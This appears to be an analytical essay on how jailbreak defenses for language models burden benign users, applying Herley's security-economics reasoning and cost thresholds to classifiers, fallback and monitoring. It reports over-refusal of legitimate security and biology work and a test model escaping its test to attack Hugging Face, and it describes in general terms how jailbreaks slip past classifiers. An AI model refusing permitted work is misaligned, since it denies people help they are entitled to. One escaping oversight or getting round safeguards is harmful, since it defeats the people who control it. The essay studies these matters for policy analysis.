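# What Jailbreak Defenses Cost Benign Users, and How to Weigh It Against the Misuse They Prevent

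## How jailbreak defenses work and where benign users pay

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it gives help its safeguards should block. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, produce text and computer code in reply to a user's request, or prompt. Their makers try to keep them from helping with certain dangerous projects, such as building a biological weapon or attacking the computers that run a power grid. In a jailbreak, the user changes the wording, form or setting of the request, but not the model itself, until the safeguards fail to block it.

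Many jailbreaks unlock little more than one narrow behaviour. Companies most fear universal jailbreaks, which work for most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as chemical weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its strongest models, that it is probably impossible to make any model completely jailbreak-proof. The company therefore stacks several imperfect safeguards, so that an attacker has to get past all of them.

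Those safeguards also affect benign users, meaning people whose requests would not contribute to harm, whatever the topic. A nurse asking about a poison, or a programmer checking her own company's software for flaws, may type much the same words as an attacker. Security researchers found long ago that protective measures can burden users more than the attacks they guard against. Whether that holds for language models depends on how much each safeguard burdens benign users and how much misuse it prevents.

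### The path of a request

A company can first restrict who may use a model. Anthropic offers its most capable model in two versions, Fable, which has strict safeguards and is open to the general public, and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Only approved partners may use the November 2026 version of Mythos, Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. OpenAI reviews applicants to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security work. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that each approval covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product, and that the most specialised models require a separate approval. These restrictions shut out some benign users and delay others while they apply.

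Once a user has access, a company can limit the length of each request. Some jailbreaks rely on very long prompts, as Anthropic noted in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and a limit leaves less room for them. It also affects users with an honest reason to paste in a long contract or a large body of code. They have to split the material, which takes time, and the model then answers each piece without seeing the others, which can make its answers worse.

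The request next goes to a classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests, answers or both for content to block. To build its classifier, Anthropic starts with a written list of allowed content, such as recipes for mustard, and disallowed content, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to generate many example prompts and answers, in several languages and in the style of known jailbreaks, and the company trains the classifier on them. The training also includes a fixed set of harmless requests so that the classifier blocks fewer such requests by mistake. In use, the classifier scores each request, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold the company chooses.

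That choice is hard because many requests are dual-use, meaning that the answer can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. To miss fewer harmful requests, Anthropic also blocks some that it considers probably benign, and calls this band a safety margin. When the classifier blocks a benign question in this margin, it is working as intended.

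Blocks at this stage waste users' time as well as denying them answers. OpenAI runs extra automated checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests, which can slow a response, and sometimes the product then returns nothing. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises these users to try again with a narrower scope and less detail, but warns that rewording does not guarantee a response. Users may also not know what to reword. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 examine everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

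A request that gets past the classifier reaches the model, which developers have trained to decline harmful requests. This trained refusal is the oldest of the common safeguards, but it is weak by itself. When Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a 2024 version of Claude without classifiers, the model blocked only 14% of them. Training can also cause over-refusal, in which the model itself, rather than a classifier, refuses requests it should have answered. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk. A benign user whom OpenAI has misjudged is therefore refused requests that the model would answer for a colleague.

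An over-refusal and a classifier block can look the same to a user. Anthropic's API reports both as a refusal, and only a further field shows whether a classifier was responsible and which one. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because a company can retrain a small classifier separately, whereas an over-refusal comes from the model's own training.

A classifier that checks the model's answer can catch harmful content that a disguised request concealed. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such safeguards, sorts them by whether they act before, during or after the model's work. Checking only the finished answer makes the user wait for it, while checking during the writing avoids most of that wait but can cut the answer off. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), written at Anthropic, describes a classifier that reads the answer in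 batches as the model produces it, along with the request, and stops the rest of the answer after a single flag. A benign user can be left with a partial answer and, on Fable 5 and 5.1, also pays for it, because Anthropic charges for the request and for the text that appeared before the block.

Instead of refusing a flagged request, the system can pass it to a less capable model. This is called fallback, and its main drawback is a weaker answer. On Fable 5 and 5.1, biology requests go to Claude Opus 5, and requests about offensive cybersecurity go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice about the switch, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the same block if the original request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing the message first.

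Fallback also costs users money, because Anthropic charges separately for the weaker model's answer, at that model's rates. As of September 2026, it also charged for some requests that its classifiers blocked before the model produced any output, including biology requests. The company says it charges for these to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. Users still paid when it blocked their biology questions by mistake. Requests blocked at the same point in other categories, such as cybersecurity, were free.

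As a last safeguard, companies store conversations and search them afterward for patterns, because an attacker can spread a project over many requests or several accounts so that each request looks harmless alone. For Fable and Mythos, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default and uses automated systems to search them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot read the stored text by default, but a small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation when, for example, the automated systems have flagged it, and a log records every access.

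This rule changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. It reduced privacy for organisations with "zero data retention" agreements, under which the company does not store their prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many of them, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model that required storage. A bank that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Organisations that could not accept the rule could keep using earlier Claude models, but they would get weaker answers.

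Both companies have since looked for ways to monitor without holding the data. Anthropic is introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitored records in their own cloud storage, and in the meantime it offers some customers Fable without retention. Anthropic doesn't charge for the new system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. OpenAI announced a comparable scheme in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), in which automated systems look for patterns across conversations and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem. These arrangements replace part of the loss of privacy with expense and administrative work.

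Monitoring can also lead OpenAI to temporarily revoke a customer's access to the model, if their traffic crosses its thresholds for suspicious cybersecurity activity. If a business has not given each of its users a separate identifier, one person's requests can cause the whole organisation to lose access. The revocation usually lasts seven days, but the customer can contact support to regain access sooner. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

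### Costs for everyone and costs for a few

Some of these drawbacks affect all users, including those who never raise a sensitive topic. Classifiers take computing power, and the system that Anthropic tested in 2025 raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Either customers bear that expense through higher prices and tighter usage limits, or the company bears it through lower profits. Conversation storage also affects every conversation on the models concerned, unless the customer has an exemption.

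The few people whom a safeguard blocks may lose answers, get weaker ones, have to rephrase their requests, or have their accounts suspended, and this affects some professions more than others. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 and 5.1 to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity work, and it does not recommend the models for professional biology research. A safeguard that blocks a tiny share of all traffic can therefore block a large share of one virologist's requests.

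Research on safeguards measures only part of this. Wang and colleagues propose measuring a safeguard's downsides by how much it adds to the average response time, how much extra computer memory it uses, and what share of benign requests it blocks. These measures are sensible and comparatively easy to obtain, but they leave out time spent rewording requests, loss of privacy, and exclusion from a model.

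### False positives, false negatives and base rates

A false positive is a benign request that a safeguard blocks or sends to a weaker model, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. For a given classifier, a stricter threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives.

Companies do not always count false positives the same way, and their figures can understate how many benign users a safeguard affects. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier blocks content outside its intended scope. Dual-use virology research falls within that scope, so when a vaccine researcher's request is sent to a weaker model, Anthropic's definition does not treat this as an error, even though she is a benign user who did not get the stronger model's answer.

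How many benign requests a classifier blocks for each harmful one also depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are in fact harmful. Take an example in which every input is assumed. A model receives 10 million requests a day, 1 in 100,000 of them is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones. That makes 100 harmful requests, of which the classifier stops 95 and misses 5. The other 9,999,900 requests are benign. If the false-positive rate is 0.05%, the classifier blocks about 5,000 of them, or 53 benign requests for every harmful one it stops. At a rate of 0.38% it blocks about 38,000, and the ratio is 400 to 1. (Both rates match figures that Anthropic has reported from its own traffic.)

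In general, with *f* for the false-positive rate, *b* for the base rate and *d* for the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches:

benign requests blocked per harmful request stopped = *f* × (1 − *b*) / (*d* × *b*)

When harmful requests are rare, a better catch rate hardly changes this ratio. A classifier that caught all 100 harmful requests in the example would still block 50 benign requests for each harmful one. The share of requests that are harmful affects the ratio far more. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, a classifier that blocked the same 0.05% of benign requests would block about one benign request for every two harmful ones. If 1 in a million were harmful, it would block more than 500 benign requests for each harmful one.

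A ratio of 53 to 1 does not by itself show whether the defense is worthwhile. It weights both kinds of error equally, although a wrongly blocked student may lose a minute and a missed request may contribute to many deaths. However, the 95 stopped requests may have been of little use to their senders if another model or a textbook would have given the same help. The value of stopping them depends on uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what a malicious person could do with other available means.

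The ratio also counts requests rather than the people who cause or suffer harm. All 95 stopped requests could come from one attacker who needs only one answer and gets it on the next attempt. The 5,000 false positives could affect 5,000 people who each try again once, or 100 biologists who are each blocked fifty times a day and give up on the model.

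## The view that defenses can cost users more than they save

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people ignore computer security advice because the effort of following it outweighs the losses it would prevent. The usual explanations for weak passwords and ignored warnings had been that users are lazy or that security tools are too hard to use. Herley pointed out that advice demands effort from everybody, often every day, while an attack harms only the few people who fall for it. Even advice that worked perfectly could save no more than those few people lose.

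### Herley's inequality

Herley compared what a piece of advice costs all users with what it saves them. Let ΔCost be the extra effort that the advice demands of a user, and ΔBenefit the resulting drop in the harm that user can expect. The advice is worthwhile only if, added up over all users,

Σ ΔCost < Σ ΔBenefit

The benefit is hard to measure, because nobody knows how many attacks a given rule prevents. But it cannot exceed the total harm that the attacks cause, which is often easier to estimate. Advice therefore fails, however well it works, if

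Σ ΔCost > total direct losses

Direct losses are the money attackers take from victims and their banks. In some examples, Herley instead counts the time victims spend cleaning up after an attack, because following the advice would also take everyone's time.

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours. The average loss across all users is 6 minutes a year, or 0.98 seconds a day. Any protection that takes each user more time than this each day wastes more time than the attack would, even if it stops every attack.

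In a more exact version, *p* is the share of users who become victims in a year, *H* is the harm to each victim, and Δ*p* is the amount by which the advice lowers *p*. The benefit per user is then Δ*p* × *H*. If the advice's cost per user, ΔCost, is greater than Δ*p* × *H*, the advice does more harm than good. If it is greater than *p* × *H*, the advice does more harm than the attack itself. Herley complained that security experts usually checked only whether advice reduced risk at all, and so treated users' time as free. He valued it at twice the US minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. With 180 million American adults online, one hour from each was worth $2.6 billion, and one minute a day from each was worth $15.9 billion a year.

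### Passwords, web addresses and certificates

Herley applied this test to three kinds of advice, including advice about passwords. Websites told users to choose long passwords with mixed characters, change them often, never write them down and never reuse them across sites. The average user had about 25 accounts but only 6.5 passwords, each used on 3.9 sites, so following the last rule would have meant remembering nearly four times as many passwords. The rules protected users against only some attacks. A strong password doesn't help if a criminal tricks the user into revealing it or installs software that records her typing. It also adds little protection against guessing if the website locks an account after several wrong attempts.

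Herley had no data on how many accounts criminals broke into because of weak passwords, so he used PayPal's total fraud losses as an upper limit. He put these at $8.8 million a year, or about 13 cents for each of 70 million active users, which would pay for roughly one minute of each user's time at the minimum wage. This estimate is shaky because the paper gives PayPal's fraud rate first as 0.41% and then as 0.49%, and applies it to the company's revenue. If the rate referred to the value of all payments, as fraud rates often do, the losses would be much larger.

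His case is stronger for phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into entering their passwords. Experts taught users to spot such sites by reading the web address, and the lessons grew longer as criminals adapted. Users first had to notice misspellings such as "paypa1", with a digit in place of the last letter, and then learn that an address can contain "www.paypal.com" and still belong to someone else. Real addresses could also confuse users. The Bank of Ireland, for example, ran its online banking at an address that did not contain its name.

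Herley estimates that phishing cost Americans about $60 million a year, or 33 cents per adult online. At the minimum wage, 33 cents pays for 2.6 minutes a year of checking web addresses. The loss is similar when measured in time. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year, and if each spent 10 hours sorting it out, the average loss across all users was 2.22 minutes. A user who spent one minute a day checking addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much. The minute a day is Herley's assumption, but even one second a day adds up to about 6 minutes a year, nearly three times the average loss.

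The last kind of advice concerned certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. A browser warns the user when a certificate is invalid, because someone may be intercepting the connection. Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Nearly all of these warnings came from legitimate websites whose certificates had expired or did not match the site's name, so he counted them all as false positives. Phishing sites rarely triggered the warnings, since most used no certificate.

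Herley acknowledged that this does not make certificates useless. Criminals may have avoided intercepting connections because certificates made it difficult. His calculation can show that a further demand on users is not worth making, because that demand can prevent only the losses that remain. But losses might rise if an existing protection were removed, so the calculation cannot show that removing it would be safe.

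Herley told Gantenbein (2011), in the interview *A fresh perspective on internet security*, that "a pound of prevention is not better than an ounce of cure". He did not want people to abandon security, but he wanted experts to measure the harm that users actually suffer, drop outdated rules, rank the rest by importance and aim advice at the people most at risk. He also warned against arguing from the worst case. If a fraction *p* of users become victims, the harm to a victim is 1/*p* times the average harm across all users, or about 270 times for phishing. Experts wrote their advice with the victim's loss in mind, but most users who ignored it suffered no harm.

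### How people respond to rules and warnings

Demanding rules can also make security worse. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, collected 139 questionnaires on password habits, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 employees there and at a construction company. Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. One employee said he did so because he had to choose a new password every month. Others added a number to the same word at each change. People who got around one rule also came to respect the others less. A burdensome rule can therefore take up users' time and also shrink what Herley calls Δ*p*, the reduction in risk meant to justify it.

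Adams and Sasse thought that users cared about security, however. Most users behaved carefully when they could see a threat, and Adams and Sasse wanted companies to explain the dangers better. Herley disagreed with this remedy because he thought users often judged the risks more accurately than the experts who wanted to teach them.

Employers can also exhaust people's patience with many rules that are each reasonable. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended on the burdens and benefits they expected from complying. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a point, then comply less. They called this limited willingness a compliance budget and advised employers to use it where it matters most. The 17 interviews illustrate the pattern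 but are too few to measure it. *Comply or die is dead*, a later study based on interviews with 126 employees, again found that conflict between security and getting work done was among the reasons people broke rules.

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, used a simulated bank account to test whether people weigh costs and risks as well as Herley supposed. They recruited 150 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, of whom 125 finished the first round and 107 the second. Participants could keep or earn up to $5 by logging in over several days, but a program might "hack" them and take everything. The researchers told each person the chance of being hacked, which was 1%, 20% or 50%. They also offered two-factor login, which required a texted code as well as a password and cut the risk by half or by 90%, depending on the group.

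The researchers counted a choice as rational if it matched a comparison of costs and benefits. The benefit was the maximum balance times the chance of a hack times the protection offered, and the cost was the extra time valued at $4.97 an hour. By this measure, 48% of participants chose correctly in the first round and 58% in the second, while choosing at random between the two options would have been right half the time. People facing the highest risk did better, at 63% and then 75%. At the lowest risk, two-factor login was never worth the time, but only 33% chose correctly in the first round because most people used it anyway. The best predictor of someone's second choice was their first. These results suggest that people take costs and risks into account, but too roughly for their behaviour alone to prove whether a rule is worthwhile.

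Redmiles and colleagues also estimated the effect of workers on the marketplace using two-factor login for their real accounts. They assumed that a quarter of workers had a 20% yearly risk of being hacked and the rest had a 1% risk. Requiring two-factor login for everyone would produce a net loss of $126 per 1,000 workers, while limiting it to those who stood to benefit would produce a net gain of $96. The researchers chose the risks arbitrarily, so the amounts mean little, but the comparison supports Herley's advice to aim protection at the people most at risk.

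The main evidence against the idea that users ignore everything comes from browser warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded responses to more than 25 million warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox. Earlier laboratory studies, including some that Herley cited, had found that most people clicked through certificate warnings. But most of those studies tested older designs, and in one, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue.

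| Type of warning | Users who continued anyway, Firefox | Users who continued anyway, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Invalid certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

So most people did heed warnings about phishing and malicious software. This contradicts the claim that they are oblivious, but it fits Herley's reasoning about costs. These warnings were almost always correct and appeared only when someone was about to open a site listed as dangerous. The browser checked the addresses, so users did not have to. Certificate warnings often appeared on harmless sites, and people ignored them more often.

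False alarms cannot be the only reason people ignore warnings, because Chrome users continued past certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users. Akhawe and Felt thought that up to 15 points of the 37-point gap might arise because Chrome blocked some important sites outright, which removed from its count the warnings that people were most likely to heed. Chrome also repeated a warning on every visit, whereas Firefox could remember that the user had accepted a site. Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. *Echoes in the Digital Abyss* (2026) concluded from earlier research that people tend to reject advice that seems more burdensome than the harm it prevents, but that well-placed prompts can change what they do.

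### The case for applying the argument to language models

Herley's argument seems to fit jailbreak defenses well. Harmful requests are rare, so most blocks can fall on benign users, and even users who are never blocked bear some of the burden. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared different kinds of jailbreak defense and found that they can make models worse at ordinary tasks, increase over-refusal and raise computing costs. Simple rule-based methods could preserve a model's reasoning far better than methods that have the model reflect, and defenses that run the model several times could become prohibitively expensive.

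A safeguard can make a model refuse more benign requests even if it contains no filter. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an unprotected model refused 8% of 100 benign requests, and 39% after the researchers added an instruction that primed it to refuse. Wang and colleagues found that evaluations of jailbreak safeguards concentrate on how many attacks the safeguards stop and frequently leave out the computing they require and the benign requests they block. Herley had made much the same complaint about security advice.

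Critics add that safeguards burden legitimate users rather than attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that models refused some legitimate requests from students defending computer systems in a competition, and argued that attackers avoid such refusals by using tools without safeguards. *The safety penalty*, by the security research group Cisco Talos, makes the same argument about professional security teams. Attackers don't need to jailbreak a model, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and they can choose one that does not refuse them. If all attackers did this, safeguards on other models would burden defenders without preventing any attacks.

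An incident in July 2026 illustrates this argument. A model that OpenAI was testing with its safeguards removed broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face asked a commercially hosted model to analyse the records of the attack, but the model refused on safety grounds. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and the switch delayed its response, according to Cisco Talos. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who campaigns for open models, argued in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that open models had made the defense easier. He still accepted that models should refuse some requests, such as those for detailed instructions on hurting people.

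Hugging Face clearly lost time to a safeguard. But the attacker was an escaped test system, not a criminal who had chosen an unguarded model, so the incident doesn't show how often criminals switch. It does show that some defenders can switch, since Hugging Face did. Cisco Talos itself recommends that security teams run a model on their own hardware, rent capacity from a provider that adds no refusals, or send refused requests to a second model. All of these take money or expertise, and buying the hardware can take months. Large security teams can manage these options more easily than small ones, and an employer may forbid them. Defenders are therefore at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than the slogan "attackers can switch and defenders cannot" suggests.

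### When the victims are other people

Most of the advice Herley examined was meant to protect the person who followed it, whereas jailbreak defenses mostly protect other people. If someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have had no part in the conversation. A benign user gains almost nothing personally when a company blocks her question about viruses, so she has good reason to object, but her objection does not show that society would be better off without the block.

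One part of Herley's reasoning is weaker for jailbreak defenses, because nearly all of their benefit goes to people other than the user. Herley took users' rejection of security advice as evidence that they had weighed its costs and benefits and decided it wasn't worth following. Even in ordinary computer security, that decision can leave out harm to others, since a criminal can use one person's infected computer to attack other people, and the owner may not care.

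A supporter of Herley can reply that his inequality does not require users to bear the losses. American banks already reimbursed most victims of online fraud, and federal rules limited a customer's loss to $50 if she reported it within two days, so advice about fraud was worth almost nothing to users themselves. But Herley's estimate for phishing counted the whole $60 million in losses, whoever bore them, and the advice still failed his test. A lab could likewise count harm to everyone. It would also have to count third parties who lose from the safeguard, such as a hospital's patients if a model refuses to help the hospital's security team during an attack.

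This reply preserves the inequality but limits what complaints and cancelled subscriptions can prove. They can show how much a safeguard burdens its users, but showing that the burden is too great also requires an estimate of the harm the safeguard prevents.

### When users cannot ignore the defense

Herley wrote that much security advice would have done more harm than the attacks it was meant to prevent if people hadn't ignored it. Users cannot ignore a classifier that runs on a company's servers. If the company sets the threshold too strictly, benign users bear the full burden, and the company does not see them quietly disobeying, which might have alerted it to the problem.

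A block, however, does not rely on the user's cooperation. An attacker is unlikely to follow advice not to ask for harmful instructions, but a classifier can still stop him. Most benign users also don't have to do anything unless the classifier flags them, whereas following the address-reading advice Herley discussed took effort every day. In this respect a classifier is more like a browser's phishing warning than a password rule. Browsers also sometimes give users no choice. In Akhawe and Felt's study, users could not bypass 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's. Chrome removed the option for sites such as PayPal, where an intercepted connection could be especially damaging, and let users decide elsewhere.

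The reply is that users of language models can still leave. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported that some security researchers were abandoning heavily restricted American models for open ones, including Chinese ones. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) described teams that switched to running models on their own computers after repeated refusals. Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, told InternetUA that restrictions were pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models.

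These reports come from one profession and do not establish how many people have left. Refusals are also not the only motive. Paolo Stagno, the technical director of Crowdfense, said his company uses local systems to search for software flaws so that the material never leaves its control. An unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so some companies might keep this work in-house even if no model refused it.

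Still, users' ability to leave affects the calculation. When employees in Adams and Sasse's study got around password rules, they made their companies less secure. Similarly, when a security researcher switches to a model on her own computer, the original company can no longer monitor her work for misuse, and she may lose access to a more capable model. Leaving would limit the harm a bad safeguard does to users, much as ignoring bad advice limited the harm it did. But some users can leave more easily than others. A specialist with her own hardware can replace the model in an afternoon, while a nurse whose hospital has approved only one model has to put up with the blocks.

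### When the worst has not happened yet

Herley could use past losses as an upper limit because the crimes he studied were common and fairly small. Phishing happened every year, so one year's losses were a reasonable guide to the next. A catastrophe that has never occurred has no past losses to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses a language model to cause a million deaths. That is an average of 1,000 deaths a year, yet the chance of seeing no such attack in ten years is 99%. Anyone who used past losses as the limit would then conclude that no safeguard was worth any of a user's time.

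The record would also be misleading because companies already have safeguards. As with certificates, a lack of victims might mean either that the danger was never serious or that the protection worked, and past losses alone don't show which.

Herley's warning about worst cases is part of the reply. A terrible outcome does not justify every precaution against it, and someone who cites only the number of possible deaths could defend any burden. He proposed estimating how likely the harm is. For a catastrophe the estimate will be rough, and experts may differ by factors of ten or more, but it at least exposes the assumption on which the safeguard depends. The objection also does not apply to misuse that is already common. If a company blocks requests to prevent ordinary fraud, for instance, past fraud losses are still a useful guide to how much the blocking could save.

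Even for a catastrophe, a safeguard's value depends on how much it lowers the risk. If safeguards on one company's model cut the imagined risk by a tenth, they would save an average of 100 lives a year, which would justify a great many blocked questions. If nearly every capable attacker could use another model, and the cut were only 1 part in 10,000, they would save an average of one life every ten years.

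## The view that broad blocking is worth its cost when misuse could be catastrophic

A company that fears a catastrophe may block many harmless requests to stop one dangerous one. Anthropic made that choice in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked. It knew the filter would frustrate legitimate users but accepted this because misuse of the model in biology "could potentially be catastrophic".

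Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find anywhere else. It also cited the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judged that several governments probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Experts in such programmes can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so a filter that blocks only obvious weapons questions may miss their requests.

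### The safety margin

Anthropic responds to disguised requests with a safety margin, a band of probably benign requests that it blocks on purpose. If its classifier started blocking exactly where harm begins, any small error would let a harmful request through. Anthropic therefore starts blocking before that point, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get an answer. For Fable 5, it made this margin much wider than for any earlier model.

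In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The margin consists largely of low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or looking for software flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic says these requests are not very concerning and it would prefer to allow many of them, but it still blocks a large fraction. The margin also includes some benign work, such as debugging.

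The margin also absorbs minor jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the classifier. If the boundary is far from the dangerous material, that user reaches only material in the margin, which is very unlikely to be harmful. Amazon researchers used a technique to make Fable 5 identify software flaws, and Anthropic described it as this kind of jailbreak because less capable models could identify the same flaws.

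This protection works only against minor jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak gives access to both the margin and the dangerous material, however wide the margin is. The picture of a single line may also be too simple. A trick that hides a request's meaning from the classifier might work as well for a weapons question as for a homework question, in which case the attacker would not have to cross the margin.

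Stricter blocking does not always stop more harmful requests. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on 1,290 cybersecurity tasks. Five of the models refused every task that the benchmark classed as too risky, but the share of acceptable tasks they carried out ranged from 37.6% to 72.4%. The extra refusals by the most restrictive of the five therefore blocked no additional too-risky tasks in this test. They might still help against disguised requests, which are the main reason to block broadly.

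### A broad filter or a later release

Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its post announcing the models, explains why the company was no longer certain that this was enough. Anthropic had become more concerned about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos 5 had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

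Anthropic estimated that waiting for a classifier that could distinguish therapeutic work from weapons work would have delayed Fable 5 by "weeks or months". The company saw a later release as the realistic alternative to a broad filter, and it chose to release the model quickly "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

If the alternative was to delay Fable 5, the filter helped everyone who worked outside the blocked fields. In early data, more than 95% of sessions never triggered a fallback to a Claude Opus model. The payments company Stripe reported that in one day Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Biologists lost little compared with a delay, because their questions went to an Opus model, which they would have had to use anyway without the release.

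A delay was a real possibility, because Anthropic had already shown that it was willing to wait. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, only to a limited group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies, and said that a general release would require stronger safeguards.

The argument still has gaps. A delay would have protected the public from any jailbreak Anthropic had not yet found, so the earlier release carried a safety risk as well as benefits. Only Anthropic could judge how long a better classifier would take, and it had a commercial interest in releasing the model sooner. A company that expects to need a precise filter can also start building it earlier.

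The argument also weakens with time, because after the weeks or months have passed, the alternative to a broad filter is a narrower one. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August 2026 but continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design. To defend those remaining blocks, it has to argue that the requests themselves are too dangerous to answer.

### One message from many senders

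*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training to set out how it wants Claude to behave, contains the most general argument for blocking requests that are probably benign. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine that 1,000 users have sent the same message. Claude usually can't tell which of them it is talking to, so its decision applies to them all, which makes its decisions "more like policies than individual choices".

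Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. A few of the 1,000 senders may want to hurt someone, but most are probably curious or want to stay safe. The information is easy to find and gives an attacker little help, so Claude should probably answer. Claude should be more hesitant if the message asks for step-by-step instructions, because fewer innocent people would phrase the question that way.

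Some tasks could be so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only 1 in 1,000 people asking, or 1 in a million, could use the answer to harm others. Anthropic applies this reasoning to biological weapons, and does not want Claude to help with them even when the person asking is probably a vaccine researcher. Conversely, Claude can help with other tasks even if most of the people asking mean ill, provided that they could do little harm or that the rest would benefit a great deal.

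A refusal can therefore be reasonable without being an accusation. The researcher has done nothing wrong, and Anthropic suggests that Claude tell such users they are probably not malicious. But the constitution does not explain how to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is too many for a particular request, which requires weighing the harm to benign users against the misuse a refusal would prevent.

### When blocking pays

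Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the extra harm that follows if the model answers a harmful request, and *c* the cost of blocking a benign one. Answering leads to an average loss of *p* × *H*. Blocking leads to an average loss of (1 − *p*) × *c*. Blocking is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

which rearranges to

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *H*)

Suppose that *c* is $1.50, which pays for about six minutes of a user's time at the rate Herley used. If a request concerns ordinary fraud and answering a criminal does $1,500 of extra harm (*H*), the threshold is 1.50 / 1,501.50, or about 1 in 1,000. If *H* is $1.5 million, the threshold is about 1 in a million, because answering a million senders, one of them dangerous, saves the benign senders about $1.5 million in total and allows $1.5 million of harm.

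These assumed values are not absurd. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,300 per complaint. An answer that made a crime of that size 8 percentage points more likely to succeed would add about $1,500 of harm on average. An answer that added a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1.5 billion disaster would add $1.5 million of harm on average.

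The table gives the approximate threshold for several values of *c* and *H*. The lowest value of *c* might apply when a fallback model gives the user an answer that is nearly as good, and the highest when a block interrupts urgent work.

| Extra harm if answered (*H*) | *c* = $0.15 | *c* = $1.50 | *c* = $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| $150,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
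| $1.5 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The rule is much older than language models. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, pointed out that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In his example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. So the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

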